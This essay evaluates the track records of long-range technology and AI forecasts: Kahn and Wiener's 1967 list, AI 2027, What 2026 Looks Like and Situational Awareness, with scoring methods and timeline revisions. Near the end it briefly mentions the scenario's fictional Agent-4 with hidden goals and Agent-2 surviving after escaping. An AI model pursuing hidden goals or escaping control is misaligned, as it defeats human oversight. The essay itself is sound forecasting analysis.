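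Staff surveys probably err in the other direction. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR (2026) also surveyed people on how much AI had raised the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own employees, who knew that people tend to overestimate this, gave the lowest answers of any group. Value isn't the same as coding speed, but these figures imply a doubling time of about seven months over the past year and much slower growth in the next, which is hard to reconcile with a steady five-month doubling.

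Kokotajlo's overall median was now November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same three people set the parameters for all the estimates.

The largest revision came less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to derive an AI-driven speedup of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) They calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August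 even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

The comparison covers only the speedup due to AI, not the rest of the story. In August the same team had judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The speedup estimate is also imprecise, because applying the same calculation to METR's whole range gives values from about 1.2 to 2.4.

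Still, 1.7 is a lot. It refers to overall progress, and making every employee 1.7 times as productive would achieve much less.

The forecasters tried several ways of extending the new figure. The milestone was now the superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to reach than the automated coder.

- Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027.
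- Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7 gave February 2027.

When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either the world has taken an unlikely path or the model is wrong. Keeping only the few runs that match what happened assumes that the path was unlikely and that the model's structure is sound. If the structure is wrong, those runs may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons, and their later course means little. Lifland and colleagues also looked for errors in the model but came to no firm conclusion. They wrote that they were publishing quickly because the matter was urgent, and asked for corrections.

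All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. The medians since the start of the project are easiest to follow in a table, as long as one remembers that the milestone changes twice:

| Published | Milestone | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
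|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | Not in the supplement |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecast dates moved later when the forecasters fixed the model, then earlier when new evidence arrived. The buggy April 2025 model gave 2027 as the date for the superhuman coder, which may turn out to be closer than the dates from the corrected versions. If so, it will have been closer by luck, because the model assumed too much help from AI in 2025 and ignored diminishing returns.

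### Scenarios without probabilities

Economists at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, built a model of the American economy up to 2030 for *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). They attached no probabilities to its results. Anyone can change the model's parameters on a website, as with the AI Futures Model.

In their model the economy consists of tasks that either labour or capital can perform. The user sets how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it saves per task, how far it replaces workers rather than helping them, and how many new tasks appear for people. Two more settings describe the labour market, where an office worker who loses a job may have to look for another in, say, construction. Because tasks complement each other, the ones AI can't do hold back the whole economy.

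Korinek and colleagues chose three sets of values. With modest change, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. With substantial change, it is 8.3% higher. With extreme change, AI does almost half of today's mental work, GDP is 32% higher and growing by 15% a year, and nearly one in five workers in office and professional jobs is unemployed. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers gave results close to the "substantial" scenario.

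Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with *AI 2027*, among other work. But their model cannot produce the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027*, even with every setting at its maximum. AI speeds up research, but physical tasks limit the gain, and by 2030 the extra ideas add less than 1% to labour productivity even in the extreme scenario. They point out that they left out some of the feedback between research and automation, so this is probably a lower bound. Their model almost entirely lacks the feedback loop that drives Kokotajlo and Lifland's model.

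The three scenarios show what would have to be true of AI for growth to reach 15%. They have no probabilities attached, so they can't be wrong in the way a forecast can. A finance ministry can use them to work out which signs to watch for, but not to decide how much to spend on preparing for the extreme case, where even a poor probability would be some help.

### What publication makes possible

Two outsiders, Johnson and titotal, found the worst errors in the April 2025 model. They could do so because the team had published its code and offered to pay for corrections. Nobody could have checked Kahn and Wiener's growth rates in the same way, because those were judgements with no working to inspect. Publication also lets people build on a model, with the risk that they copy its mistakes. The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, a later scenario, draws heavily on Dean's estimates, and a METR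 researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model (METR, 2026).

Published code also lets readers see how much of a forecast is opinion. Fixing the bug in the timelines model took a few lines of code and moved the forecast by nine months, while the choice between a steady and an accelerating curve moved it by years. Inspecting the code can't show which curve is right, because the code correctly implements the one the forecasters chose. More data will eventually help, but curves that fit the past equally well diverge only later, when the forecast may no longer be useful.

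Publishing the numbers doesn't prevent false precision either. A table that gives 1.4 months for learning to handle several projects at once looks like a measurement, though Lifland's range was half a month to four months. The team did publish its ranges, and in April 2025 Lifland's overall range for the superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. But a story needs a single date for each event, so *AI 2027* has the superhuman coder arrive in March 2027.

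## How the hundred predictions of 1967 turned out

Most of the AI forecasters' dates are still in the future, but the deadline for Kahn and Wiener's hundred technical innovations passed about 25 years ago. Kahn and Wiener had presented almost all of the hundred as close to certain. By the most careful count, about 45 had happened by the deadline.

### What was on the list

When Kahn and Wiener printed the list in *Daedalus*, they expected most readers to see the first 25 items as plain progress and to argue about the next 25. They added the last 50 partly because they found them interesting and partly to show that a list of this length "can be produced fairly easily". They thanked four people for suggestions and gave no other account of how they chose the items. *The Year 2000* also has a list of 25 less likely possibilities, including "true" artificial intelligence, and a list of ten that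 are even more speculative.

Some of the hundred predictions are easy to check. Number 82, "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers", came true, and number 35, "Human hibernation for relatively extensive periods (months to years)", did not. Others are too vague to test. Number 17, "New techniques in adult education", could hardly have failed to come true in thirty-three years. Number 48, "'Nonharmful' methods of 'overindulging'", could mean diet cola, which was already on sale in 1967, or something that hasn't been invented yet.

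Twenty-one of the hundred predictions begin with the word "new", and something new turns up in almost every field over a third of a century. Some of these predictions include examples, which make them easier to judge, but Kahn and Wiener didn't say how many of the examples had to arrive. Number 5, new airborne vehicles, covers hovercraft, planes that take off vertically or from short runways, "superhelicopters" and giant supersonic jets. Hovercraft and vertical take-off planes came into use, but giant supersonic jets did not.

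### Albright's panel

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported the fullest attempt to mark the list. Eight reviewers from industry and universities, with experience in a range of sciences, graded all hundred items independently. Muehlhauser gives their scale:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true
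3. "Not Yet": it hasn't happened but might
4. "Oops": just wrong
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight grades and counted a prediction as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed.

This scale mixes two judgements, whether something happened and how impressive it was to predict it, so averaging the grades can produce odd results. If four reviewers gave a prediction a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, it would average exactly 2 and pass, though half the panel thought it hadn't happened. If seven gave it a 2 and one gave it a 3, it would average 2.125 and fail. Muehlhauser noted that averaging ranked grades is technically improper, but guessed that it made little difference to the overall result. That is probably true of the total, but not of predictions near the cutoff.

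The reviewers gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to long and short hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap, effective ground-based missile defence. They disagreed widely about how many of the hundred predictions had come true. They agreed most on clearly worded predictions, such as satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

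Three of the four best items concern computers or communications, and that field also had the best record across the whole list. Albright sorted the predictions into nine fields, which the Bell Labs abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) lists as infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the predictions in computers and communication were right, compared with about half or less in every other field. If roughly twenty of the hundred predictions belonged to computers and communication, about 16 of those came true, as did about 29 of the other eighty, or 36%.

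### Why computing did better

Albright's explanation is that computing and communications had sustained trends that people could already see in 1967. The machines kept getting more capable and cheaper. Lower prices let more people experiment with them and find uses for them, which brought in more money and ideas and kept the trend going. Albright advised forecasters to look for other technologies with the same combination.

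Even without hindsight, a forecaster who applied Albright's condition in 1967 would have had good reason to trust predictions about computers more than predictions about fast aircraft. The condition requires costs to fall as well as performance to improve. Airliners had been getting faster for decades, and Kahn and Wiener took supersonic travel so much for granted that their example of a spectacular advance was crossing an ocean by rocket in twenty or thirty minutes. But supersonic flight never became cheap. Concorde entered service in 1976, and airliners have not become faster since. The forecaster would still have had to guess how long computing costs would keep falling.

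Another set of predictions offers some support. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) checked old forecasts about weapons and military equipment and suggested, as a hypothesis, that those about sensing and processing information tended to be more accurate than the rest. Still, the two lists come from different fields, and in both, predictions seem to have been more accurate in the area that AI forecasters care about most. They don't show that anyone can predict a change in the trend itself.

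### Other judges, other scores

Andy Hines, who runs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, was surprised that Albright's figure was so low. He had estimated that his and his colleagues' forecasts were about 67% accurate, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own. So Hines graded the hundred predictions himself, trying to be strict, and found that 49 had clearly happened by the turn of the century and another 25 had come close.

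Rantanen (2007) was much harsher and judged that only about 20 of the hundred predictions had happened by 2000. One of these was cheap home video recording.

Hines and Rantanen checked the same list against the same history, but their counts differ by more than a factor of two. Much of that gap must come from the near misses. Hines had 25 of them, so the success rate could be reported as 49% or 74%, depending on whether near misses count as correct. The military study leaves similar room for interpretation, since 81% of its forecasts were at least partly correct, but that figure doesn't show how much of each forecast was right.

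Rantanen was also pleased with the result and called some of the forecasts "incredibly accurate". The twenty or so hits encouraged him to publish a hundred predictions of his own for 2007 to 2040. Muehlhauser used Albright's figure, which was more than twice as high, yet concluded that Kahn and Wiener had done badly. Twenty hits are enough to show that people can sometimes foresee a technology decades ahead, but Muehlhauser wanted to know whether Kahn and Wiener's confidence was justified.

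### How likely was "very likely"?

Kahn and Wiener expressed their confidence in several ways. In Daedalus they wrote that innovation in these areas would "almost certainly occur", but in the heading above they called the innovations "likely". In the book they called them "very likely". The differences matter because readers take "likely" to mean anything from about 30% to 80%.

The book does contain numbers, but they are ambiguous. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each item "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and usually long before. They added in brackets, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." Muehlhauser considered two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the hundred predictions to come true, or they may have thought that 90 to 95 of them each had a great likelihood of coming true, where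 "great" means something like 65% to 90%.

Muehlhauser preferred the first reading because Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" items and gave them odds as high as 83%. If the main hundred were more likely than those items, each must have had a chance above 83%.

The second reading fits the wording better, since one can agree that each item is very likely without expecting every one to succeed. But the choice of reading hardly matters if "great likelihood" meant a chance above 83%. With at least 90 items at that likelihood, Kahn and Wiener should have expected at least 75 successes, and Albright's panel found about 45. They were overconfident unless they used "great likelihood" to mean a chance only slightly above 50%.

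Muehlhauser compared this with research on calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. When untrained people say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general knowledge questions, they are usually right 70% to 80% of the time. Kahn and Wiener did much worse, though predicting the next thirty-three years is much harder than answering quiz questions.

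A standard way to put a number on this is the Brier score. For each prediction, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the difference, then average the squares. Zero is perfect. If Kahn and Wiener gave every item 90% and 45 came true, their score is

[45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 55 × (0 − 0.9)²] / 100 = 0.45.

A forecaster who knew nothing and gave every item a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener had given every item an 83% chance, they would have scored 0.39, which is still worse.

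In the forecasters' defence, many of the hundred predictions depend on the same few assumptions, so they are not independent tests. One wrong assumption can make a dozen predictions fail. If chips had stopped getting cheaper in 1970, for example, most of the computing predictions would have failed together. This makes a very bad score less surprising, but it is also a reason the forecasters should have been less sure of each prediction.

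### What a score needs

To score a prediction properly, a judge has to know what event would count, when it should happen by, and how probable the forecaster thought it was. The judge should be someone other than the forecaster and should preferably set the rules before the outcome is known. The hundred innovations partly meet these conditions. Only some describe a clear event. They share one deadline and one loosely worded probability, and thirty-five years later Albright's reviewers had to work out what the items meant.

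The deadline matters because a simple count of hits scores a prediction that comes true late the same as one that never does. Number 68, for example, is "Recoverable boosters for economic space launching". From 1981 the Space Shuttle's boosters came down by parachute and flew again, but its launches were never economic. SpaceX began reusing boosters on much cheaper rockets in 2017, so the prediction was half right by 2000 and right seventeen years later.

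Kahn and Wiener's skill depends on how hard their predictions were, which even a perfect count of hits wouldn't show. In his Daedalus essay on judging predictions, Iklé warned that "trivial, useless, boring, or even harmful" predictions can also come true. In 1967 the laser was seven years old and large companies already used computers for their payrolls, so two of the panel's four favourite predictions may have looked safe. Forty-five hits would be astonishing if informed people in 1967 would have given the average prediction a 10% chance, but poor if they would have given it 60%. Muehlhauser noted that nobody asked experts at the time, so there is nothing to compare the result with.

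A hit rate also gives every item the same weight. "Widespread use of improved fluid amplifiers" counts as much as the spread of computers through business, though the second would have mattered far more to anyone planning for 2000. The rate doesn't reflect what Kahn and Wiener left out, either. Medical scanning isn't on their list, although doctors first scanned a patient with a CT scanner in 1971 and the machine changed medicine within a few years.

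### Compared with other long-range forecasts

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study by the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology for Open Philanthropy, provides a rough comparison. The team took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead, and discarded eight as too vague to assess. They normally wanted two independent sources for each outcome, and could establish the outcomes of only 435 forecasts.

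A forecast that named a single year succeeded if the event happened within a margin of 30% of the time between the forecast and that year, in either direction. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. This rule counts a forecast as a failure if the event comes too early, which Albright's did not, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

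Of the 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* that the team could check, 12 (37.5%) succeeded, compared with 35% of all 435 forecasts. Thirty-two forecasts are too few for that difference to mean anything, so Kahn and Wiener look about average. They did better than a 1964 RAND study based on expert opinion, in which about one forecast in six succeeded. But the RAND study covered different questions, some of them very strange. For example, one forecast was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

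Mullins also compared methods. Leaving out two groups with fewer than ten forecasts each, the results were:

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in numerical data | 80 | 48% |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Scenarios may have a poor record because forecasters used them on harder subjects. More than half of the economic forecasts came from games and scenarios, and the economy was the hardest subject, with a success rate of 18% against 37% for technology. Mullins said it would take a larger sample to tell whether the method or the subject was to blame. Still, the better record of trend forecasts fits Albright's explanation, and trend forecasts also did better in an earlier study of technology forecasts by the same team.

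Mullins classified *The Year 2000* under games and scenarios, but the team graded individual statements from it rather than whole sequences of events. Kahn and Wiener presented the hundred innovations under one of their thirteen trends, the growth of science and technology, and described their scenarios, the standard world and its eight variations, separately. Those worlds differ in politics, and none depends on human hibernation, one of the hundred innovations. Apart from figures such as GNP, they contain few dated claims that a panel like Albright's could have graded.

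## How the AI scenarios' dated predictions are turning out

The AI scenarios put dates on most of their events, so people can check them before the period they cover ends. That period is nearly over for Kokotajlo's 2021 post *What 2026 looks like*, which was right about most of the technology and wrong about much of the politics. Twenty months into the period covered by *AI 2027*, AI has progressed somewhat more slowly than the scenario predicted, though faster than most other forecasters expected.

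### *What 2026 looks like*, year by year

Kokotajlo wrote the post fifteen months before ChatGPT came out. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through it with him in an interview. These are its main predictions:

| Year | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI companies earn enough to recover training costs of over $100 million within about a year | Right |
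| 2024 | The US restricts chip sales to China | It did so in late 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories end the chip shortage | The factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| 2024–26 | AI propaganda spreads, and political camps retreat to separate internets | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Developers gain more from letting models work longer than from making them bigger | Largely right |
| 2025 | Developers create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy | Agents came, but from training on maths, code and web research |
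| 2026 | AI assistants arrive, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Right, though the number of users was too low |

Kokotajlo predicted the technology correctly by repeatedly asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text can be turned into a chatbot. A chatbot can write "notes to self" before it answers, which people now call chain of thought. Several such models can check and direct one another. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and developers now call them agent frameworks. He told Collier that he was lucky to get the exact years right.

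The same habit worked badly in politics. In 2021 he thought many technology companies were moderating speech in favour of the left, and he expected them to do this more effectively with AI until their opponents built their own internet. Instead the companies moderated less, and some changed sides. He conceded to Collier that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but he also thought the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, which would make the prediction impossible to score.

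Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long anything physical takes, and the chip factories fit that pattern. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. But an app can spread much faster than a company can build a factory, so his example doesn't really answer Collier's objection.

### Who marked it, and how

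Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions, including the chip restrictions and propaganda. An outside grader was less generous. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) took 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and marked each as right, partly right or wrong:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
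| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Overall, 54% of the predictions were fully right, with the share falling from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Such a decline is natural in a story where each year builds on the one before.

The grader spent about an hour on this, relying mostly on intuition and a few quick searches. Some of the claims are very easy, such as "The hype is building". People disagree about others. The grader considered the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models one of the most impressive hits, while Collier counted it as a miss because some bigger models did appear. The grader considered the prediction that the hype would fade in 2024 one of the worst, but one reader replied that it was completely right.

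For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review that makes about ten predictions for the following year and then grades its own results, got 33 of 69 right, or 48%. Kokotajlo did slightly better while predicting up to three years ahead. The two sets of predictions differ too much in difficulty for the gap to mean much, but his record is clearly good.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked the post claim by claim this December and found the same split between technology and politics. Most of the technical forecasts came true, while most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. Nardo thinks the successful forecasters did well because they trusted straight lines on a logarithmic graph when others found the results too strange. Politics seldom has such lines to extend. Nardo expects politics, the economy and culture to matter more from now on, in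 which case this kind of track record will be worth less.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains more numbers, and its authors graded the first batch themselves. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured the pace of real events relative to the story. A pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the story, and a pace of 0.5 means that a change which takes six months in the story takes a year in reality.

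OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The rise took about six months instead of two or three, so it happened at roughly 0.4 times the predicted pace.

They also graded SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI has to fix 500 real problems from software projects. The best score started at 72%, and *AI 2027* predicted it would reach 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.19 times the predicted pace, assuming linear progress. By the end of the year the best score was 80.9%, which was still only two thirds of the gain predicted for mid-2025. Over such a short period, the grade depends heavily on when companies release their models.

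Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that progress has been about 65% as fast as predicted. They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Taken individually, the fifteen predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because seven of the fifteen concern compute, which was mostly on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged only about 53%. The forecasters preferred the lower figure because their main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute. That seems the right choice, even though it makes their predictions look less accurate.

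The grades for two of the other items depend heavily on which prediction the grader compares reality with. The first is METR's 80% time horizon. Measured against a typical run of the April 2025 model that fits the story, progress was 1.04 times the predicted pace, or about on schedule. Measured against the faulty graph that the team had shared widely, it was 0.66 times the predicted pace, or about a third too slow.

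The second is uplift, the speedup that AI gives to AI research. It came out far behind the prediction, mainly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of where it started. Suppose they had expected the speedup to rise from 10% to 30% in a year, and later decided that it had risen from 3% to 12%. Measured from the original 10%, it has moved 2 of the expected 20 points, a pace of 0.1, although it has quadrupled. On the blog Second Thoughts, a critic objected that the 65% rested largely on benchmarks and datacentres while uplift lagged. The forecasters answered that their low figure for uplift described its pace rather than its level, and that they hadn't been sure how to handle the revised starting point.

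The qualitative predictions did better, though they were easier to get right. *AI 2027* said that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could, for example, order a burrito, and that few people would use them. In July 2025 OpenAI launched an agent with an animation that showed it booking a trip, and the agent struggled to find users. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave themselves little credit for describing how companies train a model to follow a written specification, because companies were already doing this when the scenario was published.

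They found one qualitative error that matters for the plot. They judged the real lead between American AI companies to be two months at most, but in the scenario OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months. If OpenBrain's lead were that small, pausing its best model would put another American company in front within weeks. The slowdown ending would then depend even more on the government's decision to hand the rivals' computing power to OpenBrain.

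### What 2026 has added

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo revised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, citing more data. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. It had dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 and the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench, one of the worst results. Some of the change since February may therefore come from dropping these predictions rather than from changes in AI progress.

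The project thought its chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less so. In it, China centralises its AI research, and the forecasters thought they would have heard by now if that had happened. The chapter's numbers were closer. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, compared with six in the story, and 12% was still a reasonable guess for China's share of the world's AI computing power.

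The largest error was about public opinion. The forecasters expected many more Americans to name AI or technology as a top national problem, but the survey they used showed no increase. They suspect they picked a poor measure, since people talk about AI more than they did a year ago. They may be right, but choosing a different measure afterwards can make a failed prediction look successful.

Revenue, by contrast, has exceeded the prediction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that AI 2027 has the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. At the end of 2025 the forecasters had used OpenAI for the same comparison. In the story, one fictional company, OpenBrain, leads on everything, but graders can compare it with whichever real company is ahead on each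 item.

Dates can be ambiguous too. One reader asked the AI Futures Project when Agent-0 and Agent-1 were supposed to come out, because the dates on the website did not seem to match a popular graph. The predictions for the end of 2026, such as a 30% rise in the stock market, are due this month.

### Outside graders

In the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* judged that progress was about a month behind the scenario. The scenario was six months old, so this meant covering five months of story in six, a pace of 83%. That is faster than 65% and close to the median that Lifland and Kokotajlo later got from their individual items.

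The most detailed outside effort is *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone who works on introducing AI in businesses in Hamburg and has no connection with the forecasters. It follows 53 predictions, and AI agents gather the evidence for a person to approve. In April 2026 they stood as follows:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
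| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker lists 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61% without the nine that nobody could test yet, and to 87% without the thirteen "emerging" ones as well, because only four were plainly behind. "Emerging" predictions have partly come true, so the score depends heavily on how a reader counts them.

*AI 2027 Tracker* found that risks were arriving before the general abilities that were supposed to cause them. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself. The tracker compares it with Agent-2, a model that appears in the AI 2027 scenario in early 2027, and so counts the prediction as having come true about a year early.

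Another retrospective, *AI 2027 Update* (2026), used Mythos differently. It was published by FutureSearch, the forecasting company that gave the most cautious dates in the original timelines supplement. The update compared Mythos with the scenario's description of Agent-1, in which the training that makes a model good at coding also makes it a good hacker. The scenario places this in late 2025, so by this comparison the prediction came true a few months late. The update also noted that Mythos fell short of Agent-2's ability to survive after escaping.

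FutureSearch found the similarities unnerving but admitted that it couldn't measure how accurate a story is. Some of its parallels are loose. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety in May 2027. FutureSearch compared this with February 2026, when the US defence secretary designated all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused certain military terms. Both events involve the politics of safety, but preparing for the first would not have made a reader ready for the second. FutureSearch moved its forecast for the superhuman coder only one year earlier, to 2031. It also took the lack of news from China as evidence against that part of the plot.

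Neither source is fully independent. The tracker checks its statuses against the forecasters' grading where possible, and FutureSearch helped write the original forecast.

### Other forecasts for the same years

Unlike Kahn and Wiener's list, the predictions for 2025 can be compared with what other people expected at the time. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people for forecasts, and Epoch AI analysed the results together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

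| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
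| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks and worse on real-world effects. They made the same mistakes as *AI 2027* on SWE-bench and public concern, so those mistakes weren't unique to the scenario. Their revenue forecasts were wrong partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculated that they would have predicted about $19 billion even with the correct starting figure and the fastest growth that most of them assumed.

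The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up, so these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give a novice real help in making a biological or similar weapon.

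People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. So even if *AI 2027* forecast 2025 well, that is little evidence that it is right about 2027. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree about whether the progress those scores measure will lead to AI that does its own research.

Todd looked at a wider group of forecasters over eighteen months and found that nearly all of them had underestimated the pace of AI progress, superforecasters and the general public most of all. On one forecasting panel, most people expected METR's time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. Todd considers *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Overall, it overestimated the pace of progress, but by less than most others underestimated it.

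In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting human-level AI by 2027 and a race between the United States and China. A scorecard on its second anniversary covered eight of its main predictions. Three were on track: AI outperforming college graduates at much office work, the growth of effective compute, and enormous spending on datacentres. Two were still open, including human-level AI by 2027, and two were too far in the future to judge.

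The eighth prediction was wrong on the scorecard's broader reading. Aschenbrenner expected open models to fade as American companies kept their methods secret, but in mid-2026 Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leading models. He could argue that the prediction holds on a narrower reading, since the very best models are still proprietary. The broader reading is used here because his case for tightening security at the laboratories depends on secrecy giving America a lasting lead. As with Kokotajlo, the technical trends he predicted have held, but his geopolitical predictions look doubtful.

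Jamie Harris had Claude do most of an earlier review, *How did Leo do?* (2026), which checked the essay's main claims against the evidence. Commenters soon corrected the review's figure for Anthropic's revenue and pointed to an older review that looked more thorough. AI makes it easy to check a long list of predictions, but in a test on part of *What 2026 looks like*, an older model without web access gave scores that differed from the human grader's by an average of 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 2.

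### Judging the later parts by the earlier ones

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 post should increase people's trust in *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he answered. He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the post but more technological change. The 2021 post involved three transitions, from predicting text to writing it, then to chain of thought, and then to agents. *AI 2027* adds huge teams of agents, models that keep learning while they work, new designs, and an intelligence explosion.

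Nearly all the parts of *AI 2027* that people have graded come before that explosion. Until then, events in the scenario are much like what we would expect if AI were a normal technology, so we can't yet tell from the grades which of the two views is right. Agent-4's hidden goals and the committee's vote are still in the future, and the vote is the kind of political event these forecasters have found hardest to predict.

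The forecasters still use the early results to adjust their later dates, stretching or compressing the rest of a detailed trajectory if events are not roughly on track. In *AI 2027*, the climb to superintelligence takes place during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, so the climb would start in December 2027 and end around mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the climb to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

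This method is more disciplined than waiting to see whether the whole scenario comes true, and it lets the forecasters adjust their predictions by a definite amount. But it assumes that the pace of 2025 will carry over to 2027. People did nearly all the research in 2025, while in the scenario AI does most of it by 2027. If AI turns out to speed up AI research only weakly, the later events may take decades or never happen, rather than simply arriving at 65% of the predicted speed.

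The forecasters' medians were also later than the story's dates, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean that AI progressed more slowly than they expected. The superhuman coder arrives 23 months into the story. If it instead arrived in the middle of 2030, Lifland's median year, the constant pace would be about 37%, so a grade of 65% was well ahead of Lifland's median.

In August Kokotajlo treated the pace as one more piece of evidence. A pace of 75% implied an automated coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% implied one in early 2028. He moved his forecast one month earlier as a result. A small change is about right, because the pace figure depends heavily on which items are chosen.

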